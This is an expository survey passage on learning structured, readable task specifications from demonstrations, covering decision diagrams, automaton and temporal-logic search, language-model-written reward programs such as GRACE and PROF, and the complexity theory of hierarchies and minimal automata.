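These values depend on the whole history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Most differences between histories don't affect the task. A decision diagram removes these differences by merging points from which the same future choices lead to the same results, and by skipping any choice that can't affect success.

Take a robot that makes three moves, each to a blue, brown or yellow tile, and has to follow only the drying rule. The full tree has one first choice, three second choices and nine third choices, 13 in all. It shrinks as follows:

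1. **Third move.** A dry robot can't break the rule with one move, so the diagram skips its choice. A robot that has already broken the rule can't repair it, so that choice goes too. The remaining histories all leave the robot wet, and they merge into one point, where yellow means failure and the other tiles mean success.
2. **Second move.** A first move to brown or yellow leaves the robot dry, so these two histories merge. A first move to blue leaves it wet. That makes two points.
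3. **First move.** There is only the starting point.

The diagram has four points, compared with 13 in the tree. Each further move adds two points to the diagram and roughly triples the size of the tree. With ten moves, the diagram has 18 points and the tree has 29,524. Skipping a choice among three equally good actions would lower the calculated value by $\ln 3$, so the algorithm adds this amount back.

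Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use binary decision diagrams, which break each action and each chance event into yes-or-no steps. For $n$ time steps and $q$ coin tosses to simulate each chance event, they proved that the size is at most

$$n\,\big(\log_2|A|+q\big)\times2^q\,|A|\,|S|\,|U|,$$

where $|U|$ is the number of nodes in an automaton that checks the task. For a given automaton, the bound grows linearly with the length of the episode. In the worst case, the automaton must itself remember every history, and the exponential growth returns. The algorithm builds the diagram by combining smaller diagrams, so it never has to write out the full tree.

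They tested this on an 8 by 8 grid where each move had a 1 in 32 chance of slipping. Six ten-step demonstrations showed the full task of recharging, avoiding lava and drying off, and one failed. The last column below gives the log-likelihood relative to random behaviour.

| Candidate task | Diagram size (nodes) | Build time | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 1 | 0.48 s | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | 1.5 s | −22 |
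| Recharge | 1,628 | 1.2 s | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | 1.6 s | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 1.9 s | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | 1.5 s | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 1,842 | 2.0 s | 15 |
| All three rules | 577 | 1.6 s | 27 |

The true task was $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, times as likely as the runner-up, despite the failed demonstration. Its diagram was also smaller than the diagram for any one of its three rules. For this grid, the formula allows about 573,000 nodes for each node of the automaton, so the bound is very loose. Scoring each candidate with the diagram takes little computation, but the diagram doesn't provide a way to find good candidates, and the researchers chose these eight by hand.

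### Finding the task from one or two demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, addressed that problem. Their method, DISS, searches over finite automata, and it needs neither a grammar nor a list of candidates. It looks for an automaton with a low score, where $D$ is the set of demonstrations:

$$\text{score}(\varphi)=\text{size}(\varphi)-\ln P(D\mid\varphi).$$

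The search alternates between guessing labelled examples and fitting automata to them:

1. Pick a small automaton that classifies every current example correctly. At the start there are no examples.
2. Calculate how an agent with that task would behave, and find the points where the demonstrator did something unlikely.
3. Generate a trajectory that leaves the demonstration at such a point, and add it as an example with the opposite label from the one the automaton gives it.

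Suppose the current automaton stands for "recharge and avoid lava". In one demonstration, the robot slips into water and then detours to touch a brown tile, although it could have headed straight for a charger. DISS guesses that the direct route would have been a failure and labels it accordingly. The next automaton then has to distinguish the two routes, which it can do simply by tracking whether the robot is wet. The probability of the demonstration changes smoothly with the value of each route not taken, so the algorithm can calculate which labels are most worth changing even though the automaton itself has no gradient. It sometimes rejects a new guess or returns to an earlier set of examples, which lets it recover from mistakes.

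In one experiment, DISS was given the parts of the task about recharging and lava, and found a probable automaton from a single unfinished demonstration in fewer than six rounds. In another, it had to learn the whole task from two complete demonstrations. Both times it learned that the robot must dry off before recharging, and its automata scored much better than those found by a search in order of size or by a version of DISS that picked the points of departure at random. The runs took 353 and 542 seconds, compared with 820 and 617 for the search by size. DISS spent most of its time computing the agent's behaviour for each new automaton, so it still has the inner loop.

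The researchers also simplified the problem by removing white tiles from the examples and treating repeated colours as one, which favours automata that don't count. The learned automata still differed from the true one where this hardly affected behaviour on that grid. If a task forbids a kind of tile that the grid doesn't contain, no demonstration on that grid can reveal the ban.

### Recent work on learning temporal logic

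People can write specifications by hand or have software translate them from ordinary language. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) presents learning from examples as the main alternative. Much recent work combines demonstrations with another source of information.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) gives the learner the task reward and infers only the temporal rule that the demonstrator obeyed while pursuing it. A genetic algorithm builds a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the learner's earlier trajectories violate as often as possible. Reinforcement learning then looks for the highest-reward behaviour that obeys the formula, and the two steps repeat. The formula can have any structure, but the search again requires training a policy in every round.

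ILCL learned from 20 demonstrations for each of two navigation tasks, and from 100 each for wiping a surface and inserting a peg. In new environments, it broke the true rules less often than any of five other methods. It still broke them at some point in 63.3 per cent of peg insertions, though usually by a small amount. Cho and colleagues attribute part of this to the reinforcement learning step, which can break the rule to get a higher reward. After four hours of practice for each angle, a real robot arm used the learned rule to insert pegs into holes tilted at three new angles.

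Language can also narrow the search. *L\*LM* (2024) describes an algorithm that learns automata from demonstrations, labelled examples and a language model's answers to simple questions about the task. Describing the task in words improved learning, as did allowing "unsure" as an answer.

A person who can't write a formula may still be able to judge whether a trajectory is acceptable. Roy and Huang (2026) use such judgements instead of demonstrations in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their algorithm keeps every formula that fits the answers so far, picks two that classify some trajectory differently, and asks the teacher to label it. Each answer eliminates at least one of the two. With a simulated teacher and up to 5.1 million candidates, the algorithm identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate. After ten initial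 labels, it needed 6.2 more on average. Because the labels directly indicate what counts as success, the learner doesn't have to model how well the teacher plans.

These methods assume that the record of each trajectory is correct. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for faulty sensors by replacing each record with the group of all records that differ from it in at most $k$ facts. The learned formula has to fit at least one record in each group, apart from a permitted share of errors. With corrupted records, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. However, the groups grow quickly, from 101 records when $k=1$ to 5,051 when $k=2$ for a 20-step trajectory with five yes-or-no facts per step. The method also needs examples of unacceptable behaviour, which ordinary demonstrations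 don't provide.

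## Can a reward function be learned as a readable program?

A program can express more than a formula or an automaton. It can count, measure distances and keep track of earlier events, and it can reproduce any reward machine by storing the active node in a variable. This flexibility makes the right program hard to find, because there are so many possible programs and most have no gradient to guide the search. Researchers have therefore used simpler symbolic forms, asked people to write most of the program, or used language models that can already write code.

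### Rules and trees

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) builds rewards from logical combinations of features. The learner starts with a long list of yes-or-no features and an empty reward. According to Arora and Doshi, it repeatedly updates the reward to fit the demonstrations and builds a minimal regression tree over the states. The tree sorts states by a series of questions, so each path through it is a combination, such as "in the right-hand lane and driving fast", that becomes a new feature.

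In a simulated highway test, a "lawful" expert avoided speeding in the right-hand lane and an "outlaw" expert avoided speeding near police cars. Most of the available features were irrelevant. The learned policy mispredicted 22.9 per cent of the lawful expert's actions, compared with 38.6 per cent for Abbeel and Ng's method and 42.7 per cent for random driving. Its average speed was 2.31, close to the expert's 2.41, while the average under Abbeel and Ng's method was 1.05.

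Rules of this kind refer to fixed features. A relational rule uses variables instead, so "a block on top of another block" covers every pair of blocks, including pairs that never appeared in a demonstration.

Decision trees can also define the reward directly. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees from people's comparisons between pairs of trajectories rather than from demonstrations. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, refined the method. It first gives each trajectory $i$ a total score $g_i$ that fits the comparisons, then divides the score evenly over the trajectory's $T_i$ steps. Each leaf of the tree, where a series of questions ends, gets the average score of the steps that fall into it:

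$$r_\ell=\frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_i n_{i\ell}\,\frac{g_i}{T_i},$$

where $n_{i\ell}$ is the number of steps that trajectory $i$ spends in leaf $\ell$ and $n_\ell$ is the total for all trajectories. Suppose two ten-step trajectories have scores of 10 and 2, and a leaf contains six steps of the first and two of the second. Its reward is $(6\times1+2\times0.2)/8=0.8$. The method then adds whichever question most improves the fit to the comparisons, and finally removes questions that contribute little.

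The finished trees had about 20 leaves and performed roughly as well as neural networks on simulated aircraft manoeuvres. However, every step in a good trajectory shares the credit, so a leaf can get a high reward just because good trajectories happen to pass through it. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) studies trees with gradual splits, which a learner can adjust using gradients.

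### A program with gaps

In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2022) have a person write the reward function as a program, with holes for the unknown numbers, as in their symbolic reward machines. They then learn those numbers from demonstrations.

In one task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The designer's program has five holes for the rewards and penalties attached to events such as unlocking the door or dropping the key. The designer also restricts the values with rules, but the rules still allow bad values. For example, if the penalty for closing the door is too high, an agent early in training may avoid the door altogether.

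Training a new agent for every possible set of values would bring back the inner loop at its most expensive. Zhou and Li instead sample several programs and score them all on the same recordings from the current agent. If program $l$ gives trajectory $\tau$ a total reward of $l(\tau)$, and the current agent produces $\tau$ with probability $\pi(\tau)$, that trajectory gets a weight proportional to

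$$\frac{\exp(l(\tau))}{\pi(\tau)}.$$

The weights estimate how often an agent trained on program $l$ would produce each trajectory. The estimate is reliable only if the current agent already produces some of the behaviour that $l$ rewards.

On the two easier tasks, a single demonstration worked as well as ten. In a two-room maze with locked and blocked doors, results held up with six demonstrations but fell sharply with fewer. Most of the saving in data comes from the designer's work, which leaves only five or ten numbers to infer instead of a whole program. Zhou and Li say their next step is to reduce that work.

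### Letting a language model write the program

GRACE, which Sapora and colleagues published in October 2025 and revised in January 2026, uses a language model to write the complete program. It has four steps:

1. Show the language model some expert trajectories and ask for a set of Python reward functions. The model can also pick out the states in which the expert has completed the task.
2. Score each program by how well it separates expert states from negative ones, such as states that a random agent reached.
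3. Give the model one of the better programs, the states that it scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and ask for a corrected version. Keep the best programs and repeat.
4. Train an agent on the best program, add the agent's trajectories to the negative examples, and return to the search.

The score, or fitness, of a reward $r$ comes from AIRL:

$$f(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D_r\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}\big[\log(1-D_r)\big],\qquad D_r=\frac{\exp r(s)}{\exp r(s)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

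If the agent's action has a probability of 0.25, a reward of 2 gives $D_r=0.97$ and a reward of −2 gives $D_r=0.35$. Fitness therefore increases when expert states get high rewards and negative states get low ones. A program has no gradient, so GRACE relies on the language model to find and fix the program's errors.

Scoring a program only requires running it on recorded states, so the search can compare many candidates without planning for any of them. The method uses reinforcement learning only in the fourth step. That step is risky because a trained agent may sometimes succeed, and its successful trajectories then count as negative examples too.

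If a reward is accurate but the agent can't learn from it, GRACE gives the language model complete expert trajectories and prompts it to write a reward that rises steadily along them. In a task with two doors, agents got stuck under the original reward but learned the task after this change.

### BabyAI, phones and simulated bodies

BabyAI is a family of grid tasks in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 tasks, including three they designed in case the language model had seen the public ones during training. A bot supplied the expert trajectories, and only the last state of each counted as a success. With eight expert and eight negative trajectories per task, the programs gave every expert state in the held-out data a higher reward than every negative state.

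They then trained agents for 10 million steps using the true reward, GAIL or GRACE. The table shows how often the agents succeeded in each case.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door in a given place | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
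| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort balls by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on all 20 tasks. On some tasks, training on its reward worked better than training on the true reward, which comes only at the end of an episode and so gives an agent no earlier guidance. But the comparison with GAIL favours GRACE, because GRACE's programs read the exact type and colour of the object in each cell, while GAIL's reward model had to extract this information from images.

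On the matching-door task, the program separated the recorded states perfectly, yet agents trained on it succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward. Recordings of experts and random agents contain few of the states that a partly trained agent reaches, so the accuracy test barely measures how the program behaves in those states.

For the phone tasks, the expert data consisted of 12 human demonstrations of setting a timer in Android's Clock app and eight each of pausing and running a stopwatch. About 800 negative trajectories came from other apps. The programs read a text description of the screen and again separated all the held-out examples. Sapora and colleagues used the programs to train agents in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone.

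The third test used MuJoCo, which simulates moving bodies. Here the state is a list of numbers, and GRACE went through ten rounds of training an agent and revising the reward. The table gives average scores:

| Body | True reward | GRACE (GPT-4o) | GRACE (Qwen3-Coder-30B) | GAIL, 10 demos | GAIL, 200 demos | AIRL, 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
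| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

On Ant, GRACE with GPT-4o clearly beat GAIL with ten demonstrations but was only slightly ahead of GAIL with 200. On Walker, its results varied so much between runs that the small differences from GAIL and AIRL with 200 demonstrations mean little. GAIL and AIRL beat GRACE on Humanoid, whose observations contain by far the most numbers. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model struggles to reason about so many numbers written out as text. The MuJoCo tasks took an average of about 2,000 language model calls each.

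They also expect programs to do badly when a reward depends on images. A reward for "navigate to the cat" requires recognising a cat, which is very hard to do with explicit rules. One remedy they propose is to let the program call a neural network that detects objects.

### What a reader can find in the code

Consider an invented program for the hallway patrol. Each time the agent moves, the program receives the label of the cell it enters:

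```python
class Reward:
    def __init__(self):
        self.visited = set()

    def step(self, label):
        if label in {"A", "B", "C", "D"}:
            self.visited.add(label)
        if len(self.visited) == 4:
            self.visited.clear()
            return 1.0
        return 0.0
```

The program gives a reward of 1 when the agent has visited all four rooms. It stores the visited rooms in a set, which has no order, so a patrol that goes D, C, B, A gets the same reward as one that goes A, B, C, D. If all the demonstrations follow the correct order and random agents rarely complete a round, the program separates the two groups perfectly, and the mistake doesn't lower its fitness. Someone who reads the code can spot the mistake and replace the set with a variable for the next room, which turns the program into the patrol's reward machine. They may also notice that if the agent waits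 in room D after finishing a round, the extra step counts as a visit in the next round.

GRACE made mistakes of this kind. For the task with two doors, it often wrote rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. For the sorting task, some rewards checked that the agent picked up and dropped both balls but not where it dropped them. Sapora and colleagues say that one relevant negative example easily corrects such errors, but someone has to know which example to add.

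The published programs contain other surprises. An early BabyAI reward function gave full reward whenever the target object was missing from the grid, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A later version gives no reward in that case. The timer reward function gives full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer isn't running. If it doesn't find a duration in the user's request, it defaults to one minute. A user might object to either choice, and both are visible in a few lines of code.

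The Hopper reward is harder to understand. It adds and subtracts multiples of numbered measurements, such as "feature 0" and "feature 5", with no explanation of what they measure. Its comments are also unreliable. One describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of feature 0, but the code subtracts 2.5 points for a value of −1, more than the 2 points it subtracts for +1. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) similarly describes programs from Eureka, another system that writes rewards as code, as useful but lacking interpretability and compositional structure.

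GRACE produces some structure when one program has to cover many tasks. In BabyAI, the language model wrote many new functions during the first ten generations of the search and then mostly reused existing ones, such as a function that finds the agent's position. A person can check such a function once instead of checking it again for each task.

### One demonstration and a task description

*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model when the learner can't interact with the environment. The learner has one expert trajectory and a large set of other trajectories of unknown quality. The language model receives a description of the task and of every measurement and action, and writes five reward programs.

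PROF ranks the programs by assuming that the expert should score at least as well as any other recording, and better than copies of the expert's own trajectory with random noise added. If $\lambda$ is the expert's total reward with a 1 per cent tolerance, the dominance score of a program is

$$S=\tfrac12\big(\text{share of recordings with total}\le\lambda\;+\;\text{share of noisy copies with total}<\lambda\big).$$

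A program that ranks the expert above 80 per cent of the recordings and 90 per cent of the noisy copies scores 0.85. The all-zero reward scores 0.5, because under it the expert ties with every recording but beats none of the noisy copies. The language model then compares the best program with the worst, explains why one is better, and writes five improved versions.

Sun and colleagues used the finished program to label the recordings with rewards, then trained agents on the labelled recordings. On nine walking and running datasets, these agents scored a total of 724.8, compared with 713.3 for SEABO, a method that rewards closeness to the expert, and 692.4 for training on the true reward. On six maze tasks, the totals were 409.4, 400.8 and 378.0 respectively. The expert trajectory was always the recording with the highest true reward, so PROF's main assumption was guaranteed to hold. It could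 fail on real recordings that include behaviour better than the demonstration.

More rounds of improvement didn't always help. Performance peaked after one round for walking and running and after two for the mazes, then fell. The best dominance score can't fall, because PROF keeps all the earlier programs, so a program can rank the expert higher and still train a worse agent.

Much of the 2026 work on reward programs doesn't use demonstrations. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of short reward functions, each for one aspect of a task, and combines them as a weighted sum. A language model adds, repairs or deletes functions after each training run, and the method returns to the previous pool if performance drops too far. It beat earlier methods by 25.2 per cent on movement tasks and 6.6 per cent on handling objects. But it starts from a written description of the task, and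 it needs a measure of how well each trained agent performs, which nobody can supply in the cases IRL is meant for.

The method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* learns from demonstrations alone, though its reward is closer to a short list of features than to a program. The method improved responses even from a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and it could train one model to adapt to the preferences of different audiences.

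### How much did the language model already know?

Eight demonstrations can't single out one program from all possible programs. A standard result in learning theory shows roughly how much prior knowledge helps. Suppose the learner fixes a probability for every program before it sees any data, and the correct program has probability $p$. If it picks the most probable program that classifies $n$ random examples correctly, that program's error rate is below $\epsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, once

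$$n\ge\frac1\epsilon\Big(\ln\frac1p+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

To guarantee an error rate of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a learner that considers all programs of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) equally likely needs about 14,000 examples. If a language model gives the correct program a probability of one in a thousand, about 200 examples are enough. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to GRACE, whose language model is given the demonstrations before it writes anything, but it explains how so little data can be enough. Sapora and colleagues also credit the language model's prior knowledge.

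In PROF, the demonstrations contribute little information to the reward program. For the walking and running tasks, they only determined which of the first five programs ranked best and worst, and which of all ten ranked best at the end. These selections have 200 possible combinations, or less than eight bits of information. Everything else in the program came from the task description and the language model.

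Language models can also write good rewards without any demonstrations. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Eureka wrote rewards that beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka had a description of each task, the environment's source code and feedback from training runs.

GRACE had neither a task description nor source code, but its BabyAI and phone rewards take the user's instruction as an input. The timer reward looks for the words "hour", "minute" and "second" and converts the time to seconds, which relies on the language model's prior knowledge. Most of the negative phone examples came from other apps, so a program could have rejected them just by checking for the Clock app.

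The three new BabyAI tasks give only a partial answer. On two of them, agents almost never succeeded even with the true reward, so they are weak tests of GRACE's program. On the third, agents did much worse with GRACE's reward than with the true one. All three tasks also use BabyAI's usual objects and numerical codes, which the language model may already have known.

In MuJoCo, the language model could use less prior knowledge because the measurements had no names, so it had to compare statistics, such as the average of each measurement in expert and negative states. GRACE still produced effective rewards on the three simpler bodies, so it can learn from data as well as from prior knowledge. But the printed Hopper program is the least informative to read. The meaningful names and rules in the other programs depend on the language model recognising what the data is about.

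Relying on prior knowledge works best when the demonstrator's goal is ordinary. If someone sets a timer but deliberately leaves it paused, or patrols four rooms in an order that matters only to them, the correct program has a low prior probability. A more conventional program may fit the same few demonstrations, and its readable code will make it look convincing. A direct test would be to demonstrate a familiar task with an unusual rule and count how many examples the language model needs to find it.

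### People's goals as programs

Reward programs would be more plausible as explanations of human behaviour if programs could describe the goals that people set themselves. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys. They collected 98 games and translated each one by hand into a small programming language. Each program specifies what the player has to do, using operators such as "once", "then" and "until", and how many points the player earns for doing it.

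The five most common structures accounted for 47.5 per cent of all structures in the programs, and the top three combine into a simple goal of throwing a ball into a bin. Half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once, so people also combined the common structures with unusual ones. A reward learner could use the common structures, but a short list of templates would miss many individual goals.

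Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates new games in the same language. A hundred people rated real and generated games on seven qualities, including how fun and how human-like they were. Ratings of generated games that were similar in type to a real game did not differ significantly from ratings of real games. Generated games of types that no participant had invented seemed less human-like, often because their parts didn't fit together.

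In a second study, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) used such programs to infer goals from behaviour. They collected 394 goals for a game in which players launch a ball at objects such as bins, portals and boxes. One participant's goal awarded 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. Participants then demonstrated each goal at least six times.

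Each attempt is a single choice of power and angle, so the program for a goal can score all 36,000 possible shots. The method spreads some of the credit to nearby shots, since a player may narrowly miss, and then assumes the player is Boltzmann-rational. It multiplies the probabilities of the recorded shots under each candidate goal and picks the goal with the highest product. If each of six shots is twice as likely under one goal as under another, the first goal's product is 64 times as large.

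Choosing among two to eight goals, the method picked the correct one well above chance but was far from perfect. It was given all the candidate programs in advance, so it didn't have to search for one. It also assumed that players were always trying for the highest score, although some may have deliberately demonstrated a range of outcomes.

The experiments also favoured goals that are easier to express as programs. The first called for games with scores, and the second required goals that participants could measure objectively and reasonably achieve. Davidson and colleagues note that everyday goals often have subjective or fuzzy standards of success. Someone who wants to be a good host, for example, may not be able to say what would count as success.

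## Does structure remove the cost or move it elsewhere?

The savings described so far come from tests on particular tasks. Theorems about hierarchies, automata and temporal logic show more generally when structure reduces the computation or data needed, and what new burdens it adds. Most of these theorems concern ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given. They matter for IRL because its inner loop solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, and because someone eventually has to train an agent on the reward that IRL finds.

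### When a hierarchy saves work

*On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) divides the states of an MDP into blocks. A block's exits are the states outside it that the agent can reach from it in one step. Two blocks are of the same kind if they have the same transition probabilities and rewards, so a solution for one also works in the other. Let $M$ be the number of states in the largest block, including its exits, $K$ the number of kinds of block, and $|E|$ the total number of exits. A hierarchy brings large savings when $MK$ and $|E|$ are both much smaller than the number of states $|S|$.

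The planner works in two stages. For each kind of block, it computes several options, each suited to a different exit profile, which is a list of values for the block's exits that summarises everything outside the block. It then plans a route from exit to exit, using these options as its actions. With at most $X$ profiles for each kind of block, the computation is of the order of

$$X\big(KM^2|A|+|E|^2\big)M,\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad|S|^2|A|M$$

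for planning over all the states at once.

Their example is a robot in a building whose rooms come in a few types. Suppose there are 1,000 rooms of 10 by 10 cells, each with four doors, and the robot has four moves that always succeed. One exit profile per door is then enough. The table shows the cost without a hierarchy divided by the cost with one. The last column uses the bound on regret (the total reward the agent loses while it learns), which is proportional to $|S|$ without the hierarchy and to $M\sqrt K$ with it.

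| Building | Planning | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Five types of room | 617 | 430 |
| Every room different | 169 | 30 |
| Five types of area, no walls between them | 0.8 | 319 |

Without walls, every cell on the edge of an area becomes an exit. There are then about 36,000 exits, and the hierarchical planner needs more computation than the ordinary one. Repeated rooms matter most for learning. Because regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, a bound 430 times smaller guarantees the same average loss with about 185,000 times fewer episodes.

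In IRL, however, the number of kinds of block depends on the unknown reward. Two otherwise identical rooms are different kinds if a candidate reward values one more than the other. If the demonstrator values each of the 1,000 rooms differently, the savings are those in the second row.

Wen and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the blocks and which of them are alike. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) also takes the division as given, but its agent learns how to carry out the subtasks and how to choose between them at the same time. For goal-reaching tasks with a total reward of at most 1, the paper's bound on the number of episodes is smaller than a comparable ordinary algorithm's by a factor equal to the number of high-level states. With one high-level state for each of 1,000 rooms, that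 factor is 1,000. The proof requires all nearly optimal solutions to a subtask to have nearly the same effect on the rest of the task. If two doors are equally good ways to finish a subtask but lead to different rooms, the choice of subtask doesn't determine where the robot will end up.

The saving can be exponential. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs a family of tasks in which regret without the hierarchy grows at least in proportion to $2^{W/2}$, while a learner that knows the hierarchy needs to plan only at the start and at step $W+1$. The paper also gives examples of tasks that are compatible with a hierarchy but in which a learner that uses it still loses an amount proportional to the task's length.

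### What a hierarchical solution can lose

A good solution to one subtask can leave the agent badly placed for the next. A taxi might reach its passenger quickly but end up facing the wrong way on a one-way street. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) explain in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* that the agent may behave badly if it ignores the value of a subtask's possible end states, but representing those values requires keeping track of distant parts of the task. Their method often avoids this tracking by considering only the variables that the subtask affects and that are relevant to the task above it.

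Exit profiles have the same difficulty. One profile per exit loses nothing when moves always succeed, but the relative values of all the exits matter when the robot may slip through the wrong door. To cover four exits whose values lie between 0 and 1,000 with a tolerance of 1, the general method of Wen and colleagues may need $1{,}000^4$ (a trillion) profiles. Even then, their bound on the loss for the whole building would be 8,000 points, which would guarantee nothing because no policy can earn more than 1,000. They consider this approach efficient only when each block has very few exits, such as three.

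A restrictive set of options causes a further loss, and *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) presents a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric that separates it from the cost of learning. After $T$ steps,

$$\text{regret}=\text{regret in choosing among the options}+T\,(V^*-V^*_{\Omega}),$$

where $V^*$ is the best value that any policy can achieve and $V^*_\Omega$ the best that the options allow. Say an ordinary learner has a regret of $1{,}000\sqrt T$, while a learner with options has $100\sqrt T$ plus a permanent loss of 0.01 per step. The options are better for the first 8 billion steps and worse from then on. More experience reduces only the part of the loss that comes from learning.

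Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much an agent loses by always finishing a subtask before choosing another. In their small grid world, each step costs 1 point, and the expected totals are as follows:

| | Agent finishes each subtask | Agent reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy optimised for finishing | −12 | −11 |
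| Policy optimised for reconsidering | −14 | −8 |

The same subtasks are available in all four cases, so the table doesn't include the true optimum. But the true optimum is at least as good as −8, so the agent that always finishes its subtasks takes at least 50 per cent longer than necessary.

The loss varied widely in their experiments. In a grid of four rooms where a third of moves could go astray, learned policies with four options took 49 steps on average when the agent finished each subtask and 42 when it reconsidered partway through, while policies trained for reconsidering took 17. In a simulated running task with two options, a similar change raised the score by 0.5 per cent, far less than the variation between runs.

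### Finding the smallest automaton

Learning a structure adds a search problem, such as finding the smallest automaton that correctly classifies a set of label sequences, each marked as a success or a failure. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that this kind of problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for many other problems for which none is known.

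*Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf, 2022) points out that Gold's proof concerned Mealy machines, which are automata that produce an output on each transition. Reward machines also have this form. For automata that only accept or reject, the paper identifies errors in two published versions of the proof for sequences built from two labels, and gives a correct one.

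A proof by Zhang, which Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, review, makes the source of the difficulty easy to see. It starts from the problem of colouring the points of a network with $K$ colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This problem is also NP-hard. To turn it into a problem about automata, give every point and every line its own label. For a line between points 1 and 2, one example marks "point 1, line" as a success and another marks "point 2, line" as a failure. Both sequences end with the same label, so the automaton can tell them apart only if points 1 and 2 lead to different nodes. The nodes therefore act as colours, and an automaton with $K+1$ nodes fits the examples exactly when $K$ colours are enough. (The extra node is the starting one.)

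The method that learned the hallway patrol from behaviour alone must solve a similar problem, because it also has to keep certain pairs of histories in different nodes.

The problem remains hard even if a somewhat larger automaton is acceptable. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, proved that if the smallest automaton has $n$ nodes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one with fewer than $n^k$ nodes, for any constant $k$, unless P = NP. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, strengthened the result by showing that, in the worst case, a polynomial-time algorithm can't guarantee an automaton much smaller than one that memorises the examples.

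The problem also remains NP-complete when the recordings are more detailed. Dumitru and colleagues proved this for a learner that sees the output after every step of a single long run, even with only two input labels and two outputs.

The problem can be solved in polynomial time when the learner has an answer for every sequence up to a given length. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with that length. With the five labels of the hallway patrol, there are about 2.4 million sequences of length nine or less. If even a small fixed fraction of them is missing, the problem is NP-hard again, as Dana Angluin showed.

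### Why solvers succeed on small machines

These results describe the worst case. A typical set of examples contains many constraints, and each can rule out many wrong machines. *DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) also shrinks the problem before the solver starts by merging histories that have the same possible continuations and outcomes. In one set of samples, this reduced 835,954 states to 644.

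The tests used random automata with two labels and 50 samples per node. The table shows one of the method's two versions. Each run had a limit of 20 minutes, and the average times include runs that reached it.

| Nodes | Average time | Solved in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 s | 100% |
| 8 | 1.25 s | 100% |
| 10 | 17 s | 100% |
| 12 | 162 s | 100% |
| 14 | 861 s | 69% |
| 15 | 1,062 s | 34% |
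| 16 | 1,164 s | 5% |

The time roughly triples with each additional node from 10 to 13. If that rate continued, a machine with 30 nodes would take nearly 2,000 years. Most reward machines learned from behaviour have three or four nodes, few enough to keep the time short.

Some simple tasks need far more nodes. A robot that has to do ten chores in any order must remember which it has done, and that takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, nodes. A logical formula can state the same task in ten short clauses, one for each chore. Using a formula can therefore make the description much smaller, but the learner then has to search among formulas.

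### Goals without a deadline

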